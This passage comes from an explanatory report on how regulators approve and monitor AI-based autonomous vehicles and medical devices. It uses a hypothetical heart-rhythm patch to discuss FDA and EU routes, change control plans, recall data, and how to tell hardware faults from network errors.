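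Reporting is also better at finding software problems than random hardware faults. Every car with the same software can repeat a mistake, which makes a pattern visible, whereas a soft error may cause one car to miss one pedestrian and leave no trace. Investigators might then blame the network. If the car stored the camera images and the network's output, engineers could run the same images again on sound hardware. If the network then detected the pedestrian, a hardware fault would be a plausible explanation. Records of corrected memory errors and failed self-tests would also help.

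### Updates after approval

When a manufacturer retrains its network, it changes the system that the authority approved. Requiring complete approval of every new version would delay corrections such as the one for school buses, but never requiring it would soon leave the original approval out of date.

The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system" that would regulate how companies collect data, train and test networks, control changes and monitor the results. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid a separate approval for each model update. The idea resembles the audit of safety management in the new UN rules. However, a good process can still produce a bad network. An authority could reduce this risk by requiring the manufacturer to repeat a set of tests on the final chip after each update and report any results that get worse.

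The UN working group has listed system updates and the thresholds for them as topics for its next phase, with proposals due by January 2029. Until then, authorities will have to decide many cases individually.

### Safety cases or fixed tests

The strongest argument for a safety case is that a fixed set of tests can cover only a tiny part of traffic. If a car stops for all 20 pedestrians in an authority's test, the result shows with 95% confidence only that the car fails in fewer than about 14% of such encounters, even if the 20 are a fair sample. A manufacturer that knows the tests can also train its network on very similar scenes. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the UN rules as a deliberate choice of the safety case over a single performance limit. With a safety case, the manufacturer has to present evidence on hardware faults, rare conditions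 and fallback that a short test-track drive would not provide.

But the value of a safety case depends on how well assessors examine it. The manufacturer selects the evidence and usually understands the system far better than the assessor. In the pedestrian detector example, an assessor might find 300,000 hours convincing without asking how many were at night. Outsiders can seldom check the argument because it contains trade secrets. Where countries recognise each other's approvals, a manufacturer might also apply to the least demanding authority.

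The argument is harder to write for new end-to-end driving systems, in which one network does everything from perception to the choice of action. Japan has asked the UN group to consider these systems, pointing out that their decisions are difficult to trace and reproduce. Such a system may have no separate pedestrian detector, so engineers could not measure the detector's lapses as in the example. They would have to rely more on the behaviour of the whole car, which requires far more evidence for rare accidents.

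Safety groups have pressed for firmer rules. The Eno Center for Transportation reports that NHTSA is funding a three-year programme with an industry body to develop performance standards. Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, an American campaign group, responded that the programme should not replace binding federal requirements. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), but calls them a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

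A few fixed tests could make approval by safety case considerably stronger. For example, American law generally requires cars to stop for a school bus with its stop sign out, and an authority can check in an afternoon on a closed track whether a car does. Failing would be a good reason to refuse approval, however persuasive the rest of the safety case, although a pass would be little evidence of the car's death rate. The authority could repeat the test after each software update.

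## Approving and supervising medical devices

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but the maker of a heart monitor usually needs permission before selling it. In the United States, the FDA decides whether to grant that permission. In the European Union, a notified body examines the device and issues a certificate. National authorities designate these bodies, most of which are private testing companies.

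### The file for a heart monitor

The file begins with the intended use, which states what the device does and for whom. Suppose the monitor is a chest patch that checks for possible atrial fibrillation in adults without a pacemaker and advises them to see a doctor. The manufacturer doesn't have to test the network on paced rhythms, but the label must tell people with pacemakers not to rely on the patch. If the manufacturer also claimed that the patch warns of ventricular fibrillation, the patch would need a fast alarm and a way to keep working after a fault, and the manufacturer would need to run a study of a rhythm that is rare and often fatal.

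The rest of the file has to show that the patch works and that its risks are acceptable. Hardware faults and network errors mostly come up in different parts of it.

| Part of the file | Hardware faults | Network errors |
|---|---|---|
| Risk file (ISO 14971) | A stuck bit makes every rhythm look normal | The network misses an unusual form of atrial fibrillation |
| Software file (IEC 62304) | Memory checks, restart after a hang | Training data, network version, alert threshold |
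| Electrical safety tests (IEC 60601-1) | Single faults, heat, radio interference | Usually nothing |
| Clinical study | Almost nothing | Sensitivity and specificity |
| Label | How the wearer can tell that the patch has stopped working | Measured accuracy, groups that the study left out |

In the risk file, a careful engineer lists "the wearer gets no alert during atrial fibrillation" as one hazardous situation with several causes, such as a stuck bit, a loose electrode and a mistake the network learned. But the evidence about each cause comes from tests that largely leave out the others. A study in which 300 people wear the patch for two weeks covers about 100,000 hours. At 100 FIT, the expected number of hardware failures in that time is 0.01, so the study measures the network's sensitivity on working hardware. Conversely, if the electrical laboratory checks only that the patch keeps running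 in a strong radio field, its tests don't show whether the patch still recognises atrial fibrillation there.

According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), a single FDA order for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera capsule covers algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic compatibility. A manufacturer could still test for each separately.

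Engineers can connect the tests by feeding recorded heart signals into the patch during the interference test, and again while they inject faults. Playing 30-second recordings from 59 patients takes about half an hour, which is too long to repeat at every test frequency but practical at the few where the patch is most sensitive.

### The American routes

The FDA sorts devices into classes I, II and III by risk, and most heart-rhythm monitors are in class II. The usual route for class II is 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. If no predicate exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route and must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Class III devices, such as wearable defibrillators, need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

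Apple's irregular rhythm alert went through the FDA's De Novo process in 2018. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it sets special controls, which are requirements for later devices of the same type. A later wrist monitor could therefore use Apple's software as its predicate but would also have to meet the special controls.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* criticises the 510(k) route because each device can inherit gaps in evidence from its predicate, the earlier device it is compared with, and pass them on to later devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, add that nearly all AI-enabled devices have used this route, which does not require prospective testing on people. The heart monitor is a partial exception if it falls under the special controls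 for over-the-counter ECG software, which require clinical testing.

The FDA has also been writing guidance for AI. Michelle Tarver, who directs its device centre, said in April 2026 that developers must train an algorithm on data that reflect the intended users and should validate it in the same population, MedTech Dive reported. Training the patch's network only on recordings from hospital beds would be hard to justify, since the patch's users will be walking around.

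The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life covers transparency, bias and monitoring after release. For fiscal 2026, the agency put the final version on its B-list, which is for documents it will publish if resources permit. In October 2026, it made the final version one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but without a final version, they have to work out from earlier decisions and talks with the agency how much evidence will be enough.

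### Agreeing future updates in advance

A manufacturer will usually want to retrain its network once it has recordings from real users. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. The manufacturer can instead describe the changes it foresees in a predetermined change control plan. As Maynard Nexsen's *The AI in SaMD Trifecta* explains, the FDA reviews the plan with the original submission, and the manufacturer can then make the authorised changes without a new submission for each. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

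A plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For the patch, it might permit retraining on more recordings from the same kind of user. Detecting a new rhythm or including people with pacemakers would change the intended use, so the plan would not permit either.

The FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps a medical worker take ultrasound images of the heart, through the De Novo route in February 2020. According to the agency's 2021 action plan for AI software, the manufacturer used a predetermined change control plan to incorporate later modifications. Congress wrote such plans into law several years later, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes. A trained person can often see that an ultrasound image is poor, which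 makes this an easier case than the patch, whose wearer cannot see a missed episode.

The plan's test protocol should compare every update with the version that the FDA reviewed. If it instead accepts any update whose sensitivity is at most one percentage point below that of the previous version, five updates could each pass and together lower sensitivity from 97% to 92%. The manufacturer also needs new recordings from time to time, because repeated tests on the same patients make it more likely that an update will pass by chance.

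A plan that checks only accuracy also leaves out hardware faults, whose effects change with the network's weights. The manufacturer could repeat the fault injection on the final chip for each update, which costs little compared with a clinical study.

### Devices that use generative AI

The patch's network chooses between a few labels, whereas generative AI produces text or images and can answer the same question in many ways. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device by September 2026, a spokesperson for its parent department, Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive. Few such devices are likely to run on a wearable's own chip. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor policy.

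The paper grades risk by how independently the device acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A program that explains what atrial fibrillation is would rank low on both scales, while one that adjusted a patient's dose of blood thinner by itself would rank high. Covington points out that the paper does not relate these grades to classes I, II and III or specify how much testing each grade needs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers, supports the two scales but wants worked examples, because the line between informing patients and directing them is unclear. It also wants the FDA to consider both the harm of sending healthy people to a doctor and the harm of failing to send sick ones.

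### The European route

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. By this test, the atrial fibrillation patch belongs in IIa and a monitor for ventricular fibrillation in IIb. But the same rule also puts diagnostic software in IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health. Missed atrial fibrillation can lead to a stroke, so the manufacturer may have to justify putting the patch in IIa.

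Either class requires a notified body, which audits the manufacturer's quality management and examines technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation. EU law has no general equivalent of the 510(k) comparison. A manufacturer can rely on clinical data from an equivalent device but must show that the two are alike technically, biologically and clinically. That is difficult for a neural network if the other device belongs to a competitor that keeps its weights and training data secret.

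After the first sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting data and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. When it corrects a safety problem in devices already in use, it must send users a field safety notice. The notified body audits the company at least once a year and must approve significant changes to the device.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device, so both versions of the monitor would qualify. The Act requires control of the training data, automatic event logs, human oversight, and suitable accuracy and robustness. It names technical redundancy as one way to cope with faults within the system, which gives manufacturers a reason to consider hardware faults and network errors together.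 The notified body can check these requirements during its ordinary assessment. As under an American change control plan, the manufacturer can describe future changes in the original assessment, and making them later does not count as a substantial modification.

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its high-risk requirements apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this date to as late as 2 August 2028. The earlier date holds unless the amendment has become law, so a manufacturer planning a launch between the two dates needs to check the consolidated text of the Act. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed to stop most of the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices, and to introduce AI rules through device legislation instead. Under the Act as adopted, a device on sale before the starting date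 comes under the high-risk requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Retraining might count as such a change, so a description of future updates becomes more valuable.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices reached 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The agency authorised 331 of them in 2025, more than in any previous year, according to MedTech Dive. Of the 1,357 devices on an earlier version of the list, 78% were for radiology and 9% for the heart and blood vessels. Results for the whole list therefore apply more to software that reads scans than to wearable monitors.

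Two studies checked how many devices on the list had been recalled. Lee and colleagues examined 950 devices in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43. A medical device recall can be a correction such as a software update, so it does not necessarily take the device off the market.

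Lee and colleagues found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. This could be partly because many AI devices are too new to have had a late recall. But recalls were still more common in the first year in an analysis that allows for this. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and the total rose by only about 1.6 percentage points a year over the next two years. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the 182 recalls, and loss or delay of a function caused 44.

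Devices with hardware did much worse than software sold on its own.

| Group (Ren and colleagues) | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software sold on its own | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |
| Clinical study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information on clinical study missing | 180 | 7.2% |

After adjusting for other differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that combined devices had 4.45 times the recall risk, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 10.7. This estimate is relevant to the heart monitor, which is a combined device. It does not show that chips corrupt neural networks, because a combined device can also be recalled for a weak battery, a faulty cable or a wrong label. Some of the difference may also come from how recalls are defined, since a company can fix separate software with an ordinary update that is not called a recall.

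The evidence on clinical studies is less clear. Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one, but in Ren and colleagues' adjusted comparison, missing information about a study was associated with only a 39% higher risk (interval from 16% lower to 252% higher). Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, with 2.8 times the odds of a recall for devices without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Neither analysis can show that clinical studies prevent recalls, because companies that run them may also be more careful in other ways.

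Even where a study exists, the public summary may include little about who took part. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) found reported clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices. They found results by sex for one of the 13 and by age for two. A doctor often couldn't tell from such a summary whether the patch works for an 80-year-old woman.

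### An alert that never arrived

Adverse-event reports should give an earlier warning than recalls. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, and malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to 823 AI-enabled devices. Of these reports, 594 concerned two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter.

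Hospital staff use the WAVE Clinical Platform, another of the products, to follow patients' heart signals and alarms remotely in real time. It had only two reports, and in both cases the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the people who should have received them. No patient was seriously harmed, but another such failure could kill someone. The Zio AT monitor described earlier failed in a similar way when it reached its transmission limit.

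Babic and colleagues use the WAVE reports to show that a small number of reports does not mean a small risk. A large number does not necessarily mean a large risk either, since many of the glucose meter's reports described mistakes by users, such as using an expired test strip. Both deaths in the whole collection turned out to be unrelated to the device. The database also does not record how many people use each product, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

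Ren and colleagues found neither an American adverse-event report nor a European field safety notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, which suggests that reports miss many problems. Some reports or notices may exist under a different product name, but a regulator who relied on the two databases would have had no warning about these 22 devices.

### Why reports rarely identify the faulty part

Suppose a woman has a stroke while wearing the patch, and the hospital finds atrial fibrillation that the patch never reported. The network may have missed it, a stuck bit may have corrupted the result, or a loose electrode may have spoiled the signal. She would not have noticed any of these failures.

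The report form does little to separate these causes. Its main categories are malfunction, injury and death, and 91% of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied were classed as malfunctions. More detailed codes exist for problems with software, output or electrical parts, but they mostly describe what someone noticed. A stuck bit that makes every heart rhythm look normal would probably be coded as an output problem. All 943 reports also omitted the place of the event, and 32% omitted the date.

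Finding the cause of an error takes an investigation, and the first impression can be wrong. HeartFlow, whose software uses scans to analyse blood flow in the heart's arteries, reported an injury after a patient with a negative result developed serious chest pain. The company then found that the software had worked and a human analyst had made the mistake.

Some errors can be seen only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 have the disease. The device is clearly miscalibrated, but no single patient's result proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. Similarly, the patch's label may state 95% sensitivity, so the manufacturer expects some missed cases. If sensitivity fell to 90% after an update, the number of missed cases would double without any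 individual report looking unusual.

An edge device makes the investigation harder because the heart signal may never leave it. If the patch deletes the signal after classifying it, nobody can reconstruct what happened. The patch could store the signal instead. At 250 measurements a second and two bytes each, a day of ECG takes about 43 megabytes, and two weeks take about 600. Radio transmission uses a lot of power, but the patch can avoid it by keeping the signal in memory until someone asks for it.

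As with a car's stored camera images, engineers can then rerun the signal on sound hardware:

| Result of the rerun | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The network misses the episode again | The network |
| The network now detects the episode | A fault in the chip, or a result that arrived too late |
| The signal is too noisy for a doctor to read | The electrode, the sensor or movement |

The method can fail because a damaged chip may also have corrupted the signal before storing it. A log of failed self-tests and corrected memory errors would help here too.

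Most investigations would probably find the network or the sensor at fault, because at 100 FIT, the rate used in the earlier comparison of avoidable strokes, hardware failures cause far fewer missed alerts than the network does. But a bad batch of chips could fail more often than its rating and cause more missed alerts than the network. Without stored signals, the manufacturer might then waste months retraining a network that works.

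### Evidence before sale or monitoring afterwards

In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for robust monitoring afterwards. The question applies to other AI devices too. It is difficult for regulators because no study before sale can include every kind of patient, and a network's accuracy can change when its users change. Tarver said in the FDA (2026) announcement that the approach should safeguard patients and advance innovation.

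Makers argue that delay can harm patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly calibrated rules could keep useful products from patients, and it wants requirements to rise gradually with risk. In the running example, if the patch finds 475 people with atrial fibrillation among 100,000 wearers, and treatment prevents a stroke within a year in 2% of them, a year's delay means nine or ten strokes that the patch could have prevented. The argument is sound if the patch works as well as its maker believes, and the extra year of study would test that.

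Critics want more evidence first. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that almost no one has checked whether these tools improve patients' health. This is a fair criticism of software marketed as saving lives, but a trial of whether the patch improves health would have to be very large. With the same figures, 10,000 wearers would have about one fewer stroke in a year, far too small a difference to measure. A trial among older people at high risk would be more practical, though its result might not apply to younger buyers.

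Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective studies or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months when the training data or the conditions of use have changed substantially, and that labels describe the people whose data the manufacturer used to train and test the device. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still looser than they should be. Owens thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products accurate but do not always do so. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expected the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their own generative AI devices.

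Monitoring after sale reveals false alarms much more readily than missed cases. In the earlier example with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 1,470 of 100,000 wearers get an alert, and their doctors soon discover which alerts are correct. The device misses atrial fibrillation in 25 people, who are among the 98,530 who get no alert. To find one of them, the manufacturer would have to give about 3,900 of these people a second, more reliable recorder. The manufacturer can measure sensitivity before sale with a few hundred patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

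For the heart monitor, the critics are therefore more convincing about missed episodes, and weak monitoring would be a poor substitute for a study before sale. But monitoring is the only practical way to learn how often the patch disturbs healthy people in daily life, or whether a new batch of hardware performs worse. An expiring clearance could combine a study before sale with monitoring afterward. The manufacturer would show overall sensitivity before the first sale, then have perhaps two years to collect the 354 cases needed to confirm it separately in six skin-tone groups.
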